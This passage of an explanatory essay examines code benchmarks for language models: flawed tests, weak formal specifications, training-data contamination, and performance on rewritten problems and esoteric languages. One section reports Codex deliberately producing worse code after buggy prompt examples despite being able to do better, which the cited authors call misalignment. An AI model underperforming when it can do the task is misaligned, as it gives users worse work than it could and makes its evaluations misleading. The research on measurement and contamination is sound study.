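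More recent work mostly measures the quality of tests directly. *CodeContests+* (2025) ran its tests on up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions for each contest problem, and reported the share of correct programs that pass (the true positive rate) and the share of incorrect programs that fail (the true negative rate). *AetherCode* (2025) had experts edit its tests until both rates were 100% on the programs it had collected, though the tests could still miss a new model's mistake if none of those programs contained it.

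Tests that reject most incorrect programs can also reject many correct ones. *CodeContests-O* (2026) reports that its tests accept 89.4% of correct programs and reject 90.9% of incorrect ones. HardTests, a collection that concentrates on extreme cases, rejects nearly as many incorrect programs (89.2%) but accepts only 68.1% of correct ones.

Another approach is to write tests with a particular program in mind. Some programming contests let participants "hack" each other's solutions by finding an input that breaks them, and *CodeHacker* (2026) describes an agent that does the same. The agent caught many incorrect programs that existing test sets had accepted. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) gives an example of a program that passed a benchmark's entire test suite but failed on an input that the paper's agent generated.

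### When correct programs fail

Tests can also reject correct programs, which makes a model appear to understand less than it does. This error becomes more important as models improve. Suppose that a set of tests is as accurate as the one in *CodeContests-O*. If only 5% of a model's programs are correct, about two-thirds of the programs that pass are incorrect. If 90% are correct, only about 1% of the programs that pass are incorrect, but about half of those that fail are correct.

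There are several reasons why a test might reject a correct program. A problem may have more than one right answer, and a checker that compares the output with a single expected answer will reject the others. (P3's puzzles avoid this because they accept any valid answer.) The expected answer may also be wrong. Liu and colleagues found faults in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. One of them, which checks whether a date is valid, contains this line:

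```python
if month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

Python evaluates "and" before "or", so the function rejects the 31st of every month, including 31 December. Nobody noticed because none of the original tests used such a date. A test that did, with its expected answer taken from this function, would have failed every correct program.

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems for coding agents taken from real Python projects. The agent receives the project's code and a written description of a bug or missing feature, and has to make the change. One group of tests checks the change, and another checks that the rest of the project still works, but the agent can't see either group. OpenAI explained in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* that the tests in an earlier version were often too specific and could reject correct solutions. It had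 engineers review 1,699 problems and kept 500 that seemed sound.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. In 59.4% of the problems, they found faults in the tests or description serious enough to make the problem extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

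In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow because they required details of one particular solution. For example, one problem from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, requires support for type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so an agent that solves the problem but gives the function a different name fails.

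In another 18.8%, the tests covered things that the description left out. One problem from SymPy, a mathematics library, came from a change that fixed three faults in a function. The description covers only one, but the tests check all three. Models often fixed the described fault but failed because of the other two.

The audit covered only problems that o3 had trouble with, so the share of faulty problems among all 500 is probably much lower than 59.4%. Even if the other 362 problems were sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16% of the benchmark, and a model that relied only on the information in the prompt might have difficulty scoring much above 84%. According to Kadam, the leading system reached 97% by September 2026. That leaves 15 unsolved problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. The model may have guessed correctly what some of the tests required and reproduced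 other answers from its training data.

When a benchmark's tests require a name that the task description doesn't give, such as `get_annotation`, a low score is weak evidence that a model doesn't understand the task, because understanding the task isn't enough to deduce the name. High scores are also harder to interpret once they exceed what an agent could reasonably achieve from the description alone.

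### Proving that a program is correct

Formal verification replaces tests on a sample of inputs with a proof that covers all allowed inputs. Someone first writes a specification in formal logic, usually with a precondition, which states what inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of the result. Software called a verifier then checks a proof that the program satisfies the postcondition for every input that meets the precondition.

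A proof can cover infinitely many inputs because it follows the structure of the program. For example, the loop from the first section adds up the odd values at the even positions of a list. The key step in proving it correct is to find a loop invariant, a statement that stays true throughout. Here the invariant is that `total` equals the sum of the odd values at the even positions visited so far. This is true at the start, when no positions have been visited and `total` is 0. If it is true before a step, it is true afterwards, because the loop adds the next value exactly when that value is odd. When the loop ends, it has visited every even position, so `total` is the right answer for a list of any length.

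The languages Dafny, Verus and Lean are common in research on language models. Dafny and Verus (which works with the programming language Rust) use automatic solvers to fill in most of the proof, but the programmer often has to supply invariants and other hints. In Lean, the programmer or model builds the proof in steps, and a small program called the kernel checks the result.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave models formal specifications and had them write both the program and the proof. The models could read the verifier's error messages and try again, usually for up to five attempts. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. These rates aren't directly comparable because each language had a different set of tasks.

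Adding a description in ordinary English did not significantly improve these results. This means the tasks tested very little of a model's ability to interpret a request, because the formal specification already defined what the code had to do. Interpreting requests is a large part of what HumanEval and MBPP are supposed to measure.

Models have much more trouble when they must write the specification, code and proof themselves. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,006 contest problems in Verus. The best, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code from the English description for 97.5% of the problems, an adequate formal specification for 57.2% and a valid proof for 13.8%. It got all three right for only 6.8%.

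Proof-writing has improved quickly, at least when models have enough time and tools. In the original 2025 results for VERINA, a set of 189 verification tasks in Lean, the best model proved 4.9% of the tasks on the first attempt. In October 2026, Ganguly and colleagues reported that their system, EasyProver, had proved or disproved all 189 statements. EasyProver uses Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without extra training. An agent works on the proof and can hand parts of it to other agents, and the hardest proofs required more than 300 agents. The system can't change the statement it has to prove, and a separate program checks that the finished proof has no gaps or unapproved assumptions.

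EasyProver had few difficult tasks left, so Ganguly and colleagues made new ones from contest problems. One agent wrote solutions in Rust, software translated them into Lean, and another agent wrote statements about what the programs do. Proofs of these statements must account for practical matters such as numbers that become too large for the computer's memory format. EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 statements within 30 minutes each.

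Agents have also done well on existing software. *SeVerus* (2026) notes that the best agent in an earlier test solved more than 80% of 849 proof tasks from real Verus projects. In its own experiments, success rates fell as the agents received less of the surrounding proof, so the earlier success probably depended partly on the human work already in place. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes using parallel coding agents to port a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks.

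### What a specification can leave out

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, which may not be what its author wanted. Suppose someone wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, and writes this in Dafny:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
{
  r := [];
}
```

The line that begins with `ensures` is the postcondition. It requires every number in the result to be no larger than any number after it, which is a reasonable description of a sorted list. But the program ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order, so the proof succeeds.

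The obvious repairs don't work either. Suppose the input is 3, 1, 2:

| What the specification requires | A wrong result it accepts |
|---|---|
| The result is in order | an empty list |
| The result is in order and has the same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| As above, and every number in the result occurs in the input | 3, 3, 3 |
| The result is in order and contains each number as many times as the input does | none |

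Only the last version describes sorting. The missing condition is easy to overlook because people take for granted that sorting a list doesn't change its contents.

Specifications as weak as this are common in collections that researchers use. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,910 verified Dafny programs and found that 3,323 (85%) had specifications that allowed more than one result for the same input. One program calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no gap is too large to climb. Its specification requires only that the answer isn't negative. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the program correctly returns 462, but a program that always returns 0 also passes verification.

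Silva and colleagues' tool shows that a specification is weak by making small changes to the program until it finds a version that still passes verification but gives a different result on some input. It shows that a specification is strong by having the verifier prove, using only the specification, that any two results allowed for the same input must be equal.

The 85% figure probably overstates the number of real faults, because some tasks have more than one correct result. A good specification for finding any route through a maze, for example, should allow several. A strong specification can also be wrong. One that requires a list in descending order allows exactly one result, but it is no use to someone who wants ascending order. The ladder example is clearly a fault, though, and its original benchmark had labeled the specification strong.

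A high verification rate can be weak evidence that programs are correct. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an existing method in which a model writes Dafny programs, and ran it on HumanEval with Claude Opus 4.7. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, so it had confirmed properties such as termination but not that the programs computed the right answer. The paper's own stricter system required every program to have a postcondition that referred to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of the verified programs failed hidden tests on a Rust version of MBPP, and 14.8% failed on part of VeriContest.

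When a model writes a specification after seeing the program, it may describe what the program does instead of what it should do. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models faulty programs along with the original requirements. Most of the specifications the models wrote did not accept the faulty program. When one did, the model had more often copied the program's mistake into the specification than written a specification that was too weak. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an example of a weak specification written by a model, for a function that swaps uppercase and lowercase letters. For a lowercase letter, the specification requires only that the result be a capital letter, so a program that turned every lowercase letter into A would satisfy that condition.

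Tests are a good way to find these gaps. Xie and colleagues had human experts review the specifications in VeriContest, then converted most of the postconditions into programs and ran them on deliberately wrong answers. They found 60 postconditions that accepted at least one wrong answer. In one problem, the function has to return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or -1 twice if the number is absent. The specification didn't require each position to be either -1 or non-negative, so it accepted -9 and -8.

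Writing a specification may test more directly than writing the program whether a model understands a request, because the specification has to define what counts as a correct answer. By that standard, GPT-5.5 did much less well on VeriContest, scoring 57.2% for specifications compared with 97.5% for code. But many people who know what sorting means couldn't write a specification for it in Verus, so the gap may partly reflect how little Verus code there is to learn from.

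## Remembered solutions and problems leaked into training data

Even a proof that a program is correct doesn't show how the model came up with it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) gave HumanEval problem 66 to ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. After answering it, the model went on to write problems 67 to 70 in order, each with its description and HumanEval's reference solution, although none of this text was in the prompt. It also reproduced the misspelling "for examble" from problem 67.

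Unit tests can't show whether a model worked out a solution or remembered it, because they only run the finished program and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Adding more tests doesn't help much. The hundreds of extra tests in HumanEval+ catch wrong programs, but a remembered solution is usually right. Researchers have to use other methods to look for contamination, which is the presence of benchmark problems or their solutions in a model's training data.

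### How problems get into the training data

In the simplest case, the training data contains an exact copy of the benchmark. OpenAI published HumanEval on GitHub, so a developer who collects public code will probably collect the benchmark too, unless they filter it out. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a benchmark's tests, reference solutions and leaderboard results can all enter training data once they are public.

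Paraphrases are harder to filter than exact copies. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, mention blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups, which keep the structure of a problem but change the wording. For example, a tutorial might ask readers to sum the odd values at indices 0, 2, 4 and so on, which is the odd-elements problem reworded.

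Translations are harder still. The description might be in Chinese, or the solution in another programming language, such as Java:

```java
int total = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < lst.length; i += 2)
    if (lst[i] % 2 != 0) total += lst[i];
return total;
```

A model that remembers this code and can translate Java into Python has very little left to work out.

Finally, developers can train a model on exercises that resemble a benchmark without including any of its problems. Codex-S, for example, was trained on about 50,000 problems in the HumanEval format. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this targeted practice "benchmaxxing" and uses "benchleaking" only when the test problems enter the training data. Kadam notes that a benchmark can also influence a model when developers use its scores to choose between versions.

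Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, found a possible result of such practice. A model with 1.3 billion parameters from the Chinese company DeepSeek solved 59.8% of HumanEval+ but only 26.3% of a set of easy contest problems. Many other fine-tuned open models had a similar gap, while models without fine-tuning did about equally well on both. Jain and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned models were overfitting to HumanEval. The practice may well have made these models better at writing short functions in general, but it evidently helped them much less with contest problems.

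No single precaution addresses every kind of contamination. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds and concludes that keeping a test set private addresses only one.

### What the first benchmark builders did

Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval by hand because GitHub already held solutions to contest problems. They had collected Codex's training data in May 2020, more than a year before they released the benchmark, so Codex can't have seen HumanEval itself. They cautioned that problems written by hand might still not be new. Writing them by hand also protected only the models of the time, since code collected after the release could include the problems.

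Austin and colleagues had similar worries about MBPP. Some of its tasks, such as reversing a string, were bound to occur in the training data in some form, and the workers who wrote the problems could have taken solutions from the internet. The team searched the training data for lines from MBPP's reference solutions. They removed the spaces from both ends of each line and ignored any line that occurred more than twice in MBPP, because such lines were probably common Python. For each problem, they found the document that contained the most lines of the solution.

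In 32 of the 974 problems (3.3%), a single document contained more than half of the solution's lines. For 91.5% of the problems, the overlap was only one or two lines. Even if the largest model had remembered all 32 solutions, removing those problems would lower the share it solved only from 59.6% to about 58%, assuming they were spread evenly through the collection.

But matching lines is a poor way to find anything except close copies. These two lines do the same job:

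```python
for value in lst[::2]:
for x in numbers[::2]:
```

The search might miss a web page with a complete solution if the variable names were different. It would also miss a solution that used another method or programming language. Austin and colleagues left conversational data and non-English documents out of the search, and they compared only the solutions, not the problem descriptions. The method can also produce false alarms. The median MBPP solution has five lines, so three matching lines are enough to count as more than half, and two programmers could easily write the same three lines independently.

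### Searching for text and for meaning

A more common search looks for shared runs of words. Reddy M and Karmakar tried this on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions about academic subjects. They didn't have the training data of the models they were studying, so they searched the web for each question. They flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word runs occurred in the top five search results and the results also contained the correct answer. Of 513 questions, they flagged 13.8%.

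Finding a question online does not show that any model learned it. When researchers have the training data, they can compare scores on problems that appear in it with scores on problems that don't. Kadam reports that popular code benchmarks overlap substantially with open training collections and that models score higher on the overlapping problems. Some of that difference may arise because problems that are common online are probably also more standard and therefore easier.

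Di, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *TRACER*, went beyond matching words in a method they published in May 2026. It compares what tasks ask for, and sorts pairs of tasks into four levels:

| Level | Benchmark task | Training task |
|---|---|---|
| Functionally identical | return the largest number in a list | find the largest number in an array |
| Nearly identical | return the largest number in a list | return the largest number and its position |
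| Shared logic | return the longest string, with a rule for ties | print the longest string |
| Unrelated | reverse a string | find the shortest path through a network |

TRACER first has a language model rewrite every task description in a standard format, with separate parts for the goal, input, output and any constraints. A second model converts each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. TRACER labels pairs with a similarity of 0.9 or more as identical and those at 0.6 or less as unrelated. A language model reads each pair in between and assigns it one of the four levels. Finally, a language model removes trivial tasks, such as calculating an average, because these appear in so many textbooks that a match means little.

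Di and colleagues tested TRACER on 540 pairs they labeled by hand, each made up of a benchmark task from HumanEval, MBPP or LiveCodeBench and a training task from one of three public collections. With GPT-5 as the language model, TRACER found 91% of the related pairs, and 93% of the pairs it flagged were related. A search based on shared words found 58% of the related pairs, and only 57% of the pairs it flagged were related. An older method, in which a language model gives a yes-or-no verdict, flagged no unrelated pairs but found only 17% of the related ones.

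The embedding step mainly saves money. Without it, the language model would have had to process 171,654 pairs instead of 13,489, at a cost of about $1,636 instead of $129. The rewriting step matters more for accuracy. Most of TRACER's remaining mistakes came from missing that two tasks relied on the same idea or from confusing neighboring levels. Even people find the levels hard to separate, and the longest-string example in the table could arguably count as nearly identical.

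About half of the related pairs in the test shared only their logic. Calling these contamination is debatable, because using a familiar method on a different problem is a large part of what programmers learn to do. TRACER's main practical limit is that it needs the training data, which the developers of most leading models don't publish.

### Letting the model continue

Researchers without access to the training data can hide part of a test question and check whether the model reproduces it. Reddy M and Karmakar removed one word from each MMLU question, and six models restored the exact word 47% of the time on average. They treated this as a sign of memorization, but people can often guess a missing word from the rest of a sentence. The models also restored a hidden wrong answer word for word 14% of the time, which is stronger evidence, although some wrong answers are also easy to guess.

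*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* avoids most of this guessing by looking only at problems that the prompt doesn't contain. The study covers 20 benchmarks and four base models, which have not yet had the extra training that turns them into assistants. For HumanEval, the prompt contained three solved examples and one new problem. The researchers switched off the settings that normally end an answer, so the model continued until it reached a length limit. They then compared the extra text with the other problems in the benchmark.

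They counted a HumanEval problem as leaked only if the model had written the full description and the full reference solution, apart from differences in capital letters and spacing. A different program that did the same thing would not count. The researchers then took the model's ordinary benchmark score and recalculated it with no credit for any leaked problem:

| Base model | HumanEval problems leaked | HumanEval score | HumanEval score without leaked problems | Average on 20 benchmarks | Average without leaked problems |
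|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 76.4% | 67.8% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 88.7% | 82.6% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 98.8% | 25.8% | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 85.2% | 68.6% |

ERNIE fell from first place to last on the average. It had also reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 35% of GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. It reproduced only 9.2% of the problems in MBPP, and the other three models reproduced almost none of them.

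These matches are very strong evidence that the models trained on the test problems, because a model is very unlikely to reproduce a long description and its solution by chance. The adjusted scores are harder to interpret. ERNIE's 3.7% is a lower limit on its ability, since a model may also be able to work out a solution it remembers. DeepSeek's model solved 76% of the problems while reproducing few of them, so ERNIE could presumably solve many without remembering the answers.

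The adjusted score also depends heavily on what counts as a leak. Some reference solutions in HumanEval+ differ from those in HumanEval. ERNIE reproduced the description for 98.8% of HumanEval+ problems, but both the description and the matching solution for only 6.1%. Its adjusted score is therefore 78.7% if a leak requires both and 1.2% if the description alone is enough. A low leak rate doesn't prove that the training data was clean, because this method can't find paraphrases or translations.

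Models can apparently remember hidden tests as well as solutions. One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for coding agents, is to write four-part harmony in the style of Bach. The hidden tests specify four vocal ranges that the instructions leave out. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi-K3.1-Pro, a model from Moonshot AI, included all four ranges. A trained musician might have guessed them, so this example alone proves little. But an automatic judge found that the model stated hidden requirements while working on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

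### Comparing old problems with new ones

A model can't have memorized a problem that didn't exist when its training data was collected. Jain and colleagues therefore built LiveCodeBench from problems on the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and recorded the date of each contest. To test a model, they could use only problems published after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. By May 2024, the collection had 511 problems, with an average of 17 tests each.

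The problems' publication dates also allowed a check for contamination. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none of those from September, the month DeepSeek released its models. GPT-4o also scored lower on LeetCode problems from November 2023 onward, around its official training cutoff. Mistral's Codestral solved 36.5% of the problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% of the later ones.

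Harder LeetCode problems in September probably don't explain the drop, because several other models, including GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3, had no comparable drop. DeepSeek's scores on AtCoder problems were also fairly steady over the same period. LiveCodeBench has only about 18 LeetCode problems a month, so the exact score for any one month is unreliable, but a fall this large on one website is hard to explain without contamination.

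A smaller drop in performance on newer problems may not be due to leakage. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) asked five leading models to forecast events that took place after their training cutoffs, so the answers could not have been in the training data. Four of the models still did significantly better on the earlier events. Zhang and Stadie attribute this to the models' legitimate knowledge becoming less useful as events get further from the cutoff. Contest problems depend much less on current events, but their style and difficulty can also change over time.

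Zhang and Stadie therefore looked for a sudden jump at the cutoff itself, measured against other models:

jump = (model's score − comparison score before the cutoff) − (model's score − comparison score after the cutoff)

If a model is 20 points behind the comparison models before its cutoff and 29 points behind afterwards, the gap has jumped by 9 points. A change in difficulty that affected all the models equally would cancel out. For LiveCodeBench, the comparison models had cutoffs in 2025, so the amount they had memorized should not have changed at the earlier dates. GPT-4o's gap jumped by 9.0 points at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's jumped by 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a significant jump at any of the five other dates tested. This is good evidence that contamination helped both models, though by much less than it seems to have helped DeepSeek's.

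LiveCodeBench no longer offers this protection to new models. Its latest public release as of July 2026 had 1,055 problems, the newest from April 2025, according to systems-analysis.ru. A model with a later training cutoff could have seen all of them. Scores have also risen so far that the benchmark barely separates the best models. *LiveCodeBench* (2026), a leaderboard from the model-testing company Vals AI, lists a top score of 90.5% on September 1, with the next two models within about a point. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models.

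*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor that takes problems from Codeforces and two international programming competitions. Kadam reports that its last public set covers July to September 2025, so a test of a 2026 model needs problems from newer contests to avoid leakage.

### When familiarity is fair

HumanEval's 164 problems are useful only as a sample of all the short functions that someone might ask for. If a model has seen nearly all of them in training, its score may reflect what it learned about those problems, but it is no longer a good guide to how the model would do on others. Learning from solved examples seems legitimate in itself, since people also learn to program that way, and a student can practice on last year's exam without cheating. But a model that has seen the test problems is like a student who practiced on this year's exam,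 whose grade would be a poor guide for the same reason.

A model may also see a problem in training without remembering it. Zhang and Stadie reanalyzed an experiment called Hubble, in which researchers trained pairs of models that differed only in whether their training text included certain test questions with answers. The questions were about general knowledge and common sense, not programming. One copy raised accuracy by only about one point, while 16 copies raised it by 21 points and 256 copies by 40. If code behaves similarly, a model is much more likely to remember a popular exercise with solutions on hundreds of web pages than an obscure one.

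Jha and Jha (2026), in *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 315 Codeforces problems older than both models' training cutoffs. Without writing out a plan first, GPT-4o solved 46.0% and Claude solved 62.2%. These rates are approximate because each program was run on at most three tests and the models had to keep their answers fairly short. The models failed many problems that could have been in their training data, so a problem being older than the cutoff doesn't mean a model can easily recall its solution.

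Results from new contests are the strongest evidence against pure memorization. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 69.8% of the problems in Kadam's test, which all came from contests held after its training ended, so it can't have copied those solutions word for word from its training data. This result is very hard to explain if models only repeat programs they have seen.

A new date doesn't guarantee a new idea, though. The APPS problem about counting pairs of lists, which GPT-2 got wrong, is an example. Each list has m whole numbers from 1 to n. The trick is to write out the first list, which never goes down, and then the second, which never goes up, in reverse. Since no entry in the first list is larger than its partner in the second, the result is a single list of 2m numbers that never goes down, and there is a standard formula for counting such lists:

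C(n + 2m − 1, 2m)

If n and m are both 2, the formula gives 5, which is correct.

Suppose a contest next month asks how many ways a shop can set its prices over 2m days, if each price is a whole number from 1 to n and the shop never lowers a price. The problem would be new, and its wording might match nothing in the training data, but a model could solve it by recognizing that the standard formula applies. The problem about pairs of lists, if the model had never seen it, would also require the trick of joining the lists. The two solutions would count equally in a benchmark score, but solving the unseen problem about pairs of lists would be better evidence of reasoning.

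Publication dates can't separate these cases. A method like TRACER could help find training data that closely resembles new problems, but for most leading models only the developers can run it on the full training data. Outside researchers can instead rewrite familiar problems, or ask for solutions in rare programming languages, and see whether the model still succeeds.

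## Changed problems and unfamiliar programming languages

Someone who knows what an odd number is can still recognize one when the numbers in a problem are prices, when there is a second condition, or when the solution requires a different notation. A remembered solution is less adaptable, so a model that has stored the answer to the odd-elements problem will be wrong when asked for the odd values in odd positions.

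Success on a changed problem is usually more informative than failure, because the model can't succeed by repeating a memorized answer. A failure might mean that the model never understood the concept, but the change might also have made the problem harder for everyone. Renaming a variable adds almost no difficulty for a careful programmer, but even an expert would find it hard to write the same function in a language with only eight symbols.

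### Chains, variables and sibling problems

Some of the earliest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who tested Codex on chains of simple text operations. One of the 13 operations replaces spaces with exclamation points, and another deletes exclamation points, question marks and periods. Applied in that order, they turn "the cat" into "thecat", but in the opposite order they produce "the!cat". Each added operation cut Codex's success rate by a factor of two to three.

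If each step succeeds independently with probability q, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability qⁿ, so Codex's q would be between 1/3 and 1/2. That is surprisingly low for operations that each take one line of Python. If Codex could carry out a single operation 90% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would get two right 81% of the time, a drop of a tenth rather than at least half. So either Codex failed at least half the time on single operations, or combining them caused additional mistakes.

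Some of the failures may have been caused by misleading descriptions of the operations. The reference code for "remove every third character from the string" removes the first, fourth and seventh characters, so "abcdef" becomes "bcef". Most people would remove the third and sixth and get "abde", which the test would count as wrong. Misleading descriptions can't explain much of the decline, though. Even if three of the 13 operations were misleading enough to cause a failure every time, each added step in a random chain would turn only about a quarter of the successes into failures.

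Codex also made errors in matching operations to variables. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a function takes four numbers, x, y, z and w. According to the docstring, it should add 3 to y, subtract 4 from both x and w, and return the product of all four. Codex's function calculates the new values of y and x correctly but never uses them, leaves w unchanged, and returns only z times w. If x, y, z and w are 5, 1, 2 and 6, it returns 12 instead of 16. Chen and colleagues compare this to the trouble image generators have in matching attributes to objects.

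Austin and colleagues noticed another kind of failure on MBPP, in which the model solved a more common problem that resembled the one it was given. Asked for a program to find the largest number that can be formed from a list of digits, their model wrote one that returned the largest digit. Finding the largest item in a list is one of the most common programming exercises, and the two requests share most of their words. The model presumably followed the familiar pattern and missed the part of the sentence that made this problem different.

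Leading models from 2026 seem to largely avoid these failures in short Python programs. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, gave several models 80 problems, including evaluating arithmetic expressions and reading a grid of numbers in a spiral. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 in Python without being shown any solved examples. Many of these programs must carry out several steps in order and keep track of several variables, so a model whose success rate halved with each added step could not have solved them all. Models might still fail on much longer chains of steps.

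### What a model can do and what it does

A model may also fail on a problem it can solve. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this by putting buggy code in the prompt. For each of 30 HumanEval problems, they wrote a solution with a subtle mistake. One function, meant to list the planets between two given planets, assumes that the first is closer to the sun. It works for Jupiter and Neptune, but for Earth and Mercury it returns nothing instead of Venus.

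Another experiment tested Codex on 158 HumanEval problems. Before each new problem, the prompt included three other problems, with correct solutions in some runs and buggy solutions in others. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy solutions, and the gap grew with model size. Adding an instruction in a comment to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

The model was the same in both conditions, so it was capable of the better results even when a different prompt led it to do worse. Codex had learned to predict how code on GitHub continues, and buggy code there is probably more likely than average to be followed by more buggy code. A larger model is better at prediction, so it may also be better at detecting careless code and continuing in the same style.

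Chen and colleagues called this misalignment, meaning that a model doesn't do what the user wants even though it can, and can tell the difference between doing it and not doing it. They considered whether strange prompts had confused Codex, but thought this was unlikely to be a large factor because the bugs were ordinary ones that are common on GitHub, such as starting a count one place too late. Their case that Codex could tell the difference is weaker, because they assumed that a little extra training would teach it to recognize the instruction.

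A poor prompt makes a failure weaker evidence that a model lacks a concept. Suppose again that an observer initially gives a 50% chance that a model understands a concept, and that a model without the concept passes 10% of the time. If a model that understands passes 90% of the time, a failure lowers the observer's confidence to 10%. If a poor prompt reduces that 90% to 60%, a failure lowers it only to about 31%. A low score is therefore best treated as a lower limit on a model's ability, especially if nobody has tried other prompts.

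Codex mostly continued text. Chen and colleagues suggested training models on carefully selected code and on human judgments of their answers, and developers now do a lot of this kind of training. It should make models less likely to imitate bugs in a prompt, but the 2021 experiment can't show whether it has solved the problem.

### New names and new rules

Python lets a program exchange the meanings of two of its built-in names:

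```python
len, print = print, len
```

In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023), Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested models on ordinary functions preceded by a line that swapped two built-in function names. After one such swap, `print` measures the length of something and `len` displays it. They compared the probabilities models assigned to the correct continuation and to the usual one, which the swap had made wrong. The models preferred the usual continuation, and some of the larger ones were more confident in the mistake than smaller ones.

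In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, also from 2023, Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and other models on 11 tasks with a changed assumption. One task used a language identical to Python except that it numbered positions from one instead of zero. The models often kept some of their ability but did consistently worse than under the usual rules. A drop like this shows that part of a model's skill depended on the usual convention. It doesn't by itself show that the model was only reciting, because people who have counted from zero for years would also make mistakes in this language.

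For EvoEval, released in 2024, Xia, Deng and Zhang had GPT-4 rewrite HumanEval problems, for instance by altering a detail, adding requirements or combining two problems into one. The 51 models they tested scored an average of 39.4% lower on the rewritten problems than on HumanEval. Many of the rewritten problems were harder, so this figure combines the effects of difficulty and familiarity. The models in all three studies are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

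Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) studied a change that should make no difference at all to a program. They renamed the variables and functions that a piece of code defines, without changing what it does. For example, someone could rewrite the solution to the odd-elements problem like this:

```python
def longest_word(text):
    return sum(text[i] for i in range(len(text))
               if i % 2 == 0 and text[i] % 2 == 1)
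```

The function still returns 12 for the list 5, 8, 7, 1, but a hurried reader might think that it looks for words.

Shen and colleagues used three kinds of new names: names similar to the originals, placeholders such as `var0` and `func1`, and misleading names taken from an unrelated function. The tasks were to match code with descriptions, search for code, summarize it in a sentence and complete partly written HumanEval functions. The models generally did worse as the names became less informative or misleading, and their answers often mistakenly described what the false names suggested. Special prompts and extra training didn't remove the effect.

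In another test, the models had to work out what type of data a variable held, and the nearby code made the answer clear. The names mattered less in this test, which suggests that models rely on names most when the answer is harder to work out from the code.

The completion task is harder to interpret because Shen and colleagues left out the problem description, so the names were among the few clues to the function's purpose. A person finishing a function called `longest_word` after seeing only its first lines might well write the wrong thing too. Shen and colleagues also note that misleading names can give human programmers a false first impression. The important difference is whether the reader corrects that impression after looking at the code.

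The study is from 2026, but its larger models include GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. It shows that the effect was common among those models, but not whether the best current models are still so easily misled.

### Five obscure languages

Sharma and Chopra made a much larger change when they kept the problems and replaced the programming language. They chose five esoteric languages, which people mostly invent as jokes or challenges. Each can express any computation that Python can, but there is far less code in these languages for a model to learn from. The project counts below come from topic labels on GitHub, where Python has 684,596 projects:

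| Language | How a program works | Projects on GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | eight symbols move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them | 2,028 |
| Whitespace | spaces, tabs and line breaks encode the instructions | 125 |
| Befunge-98 | the computer moves around a two-dimensional grid of symbols | 86 |
| Unlambda | everything is a function, and there are no variables | 25 |
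| Shakespeare | the program is a play, and the characters' dialogue does the calculations | 11 |

Brainfuck shows how difficult simple tasks can become. Each cell holds a number from 0 to 255. The symbols `+` and `-` add or subtract 1, `>` and `<` move to the next or previous cell, and brackets repeat the code inside them until the current cell is 0. This program adds the first cell to the second:

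```text
[->+<]
```

If the cells contain 2 and 3, the loop runs twice, each time subtracting 1 from the first cell and adding 1 to the second. The cells then contain 0 and 5.

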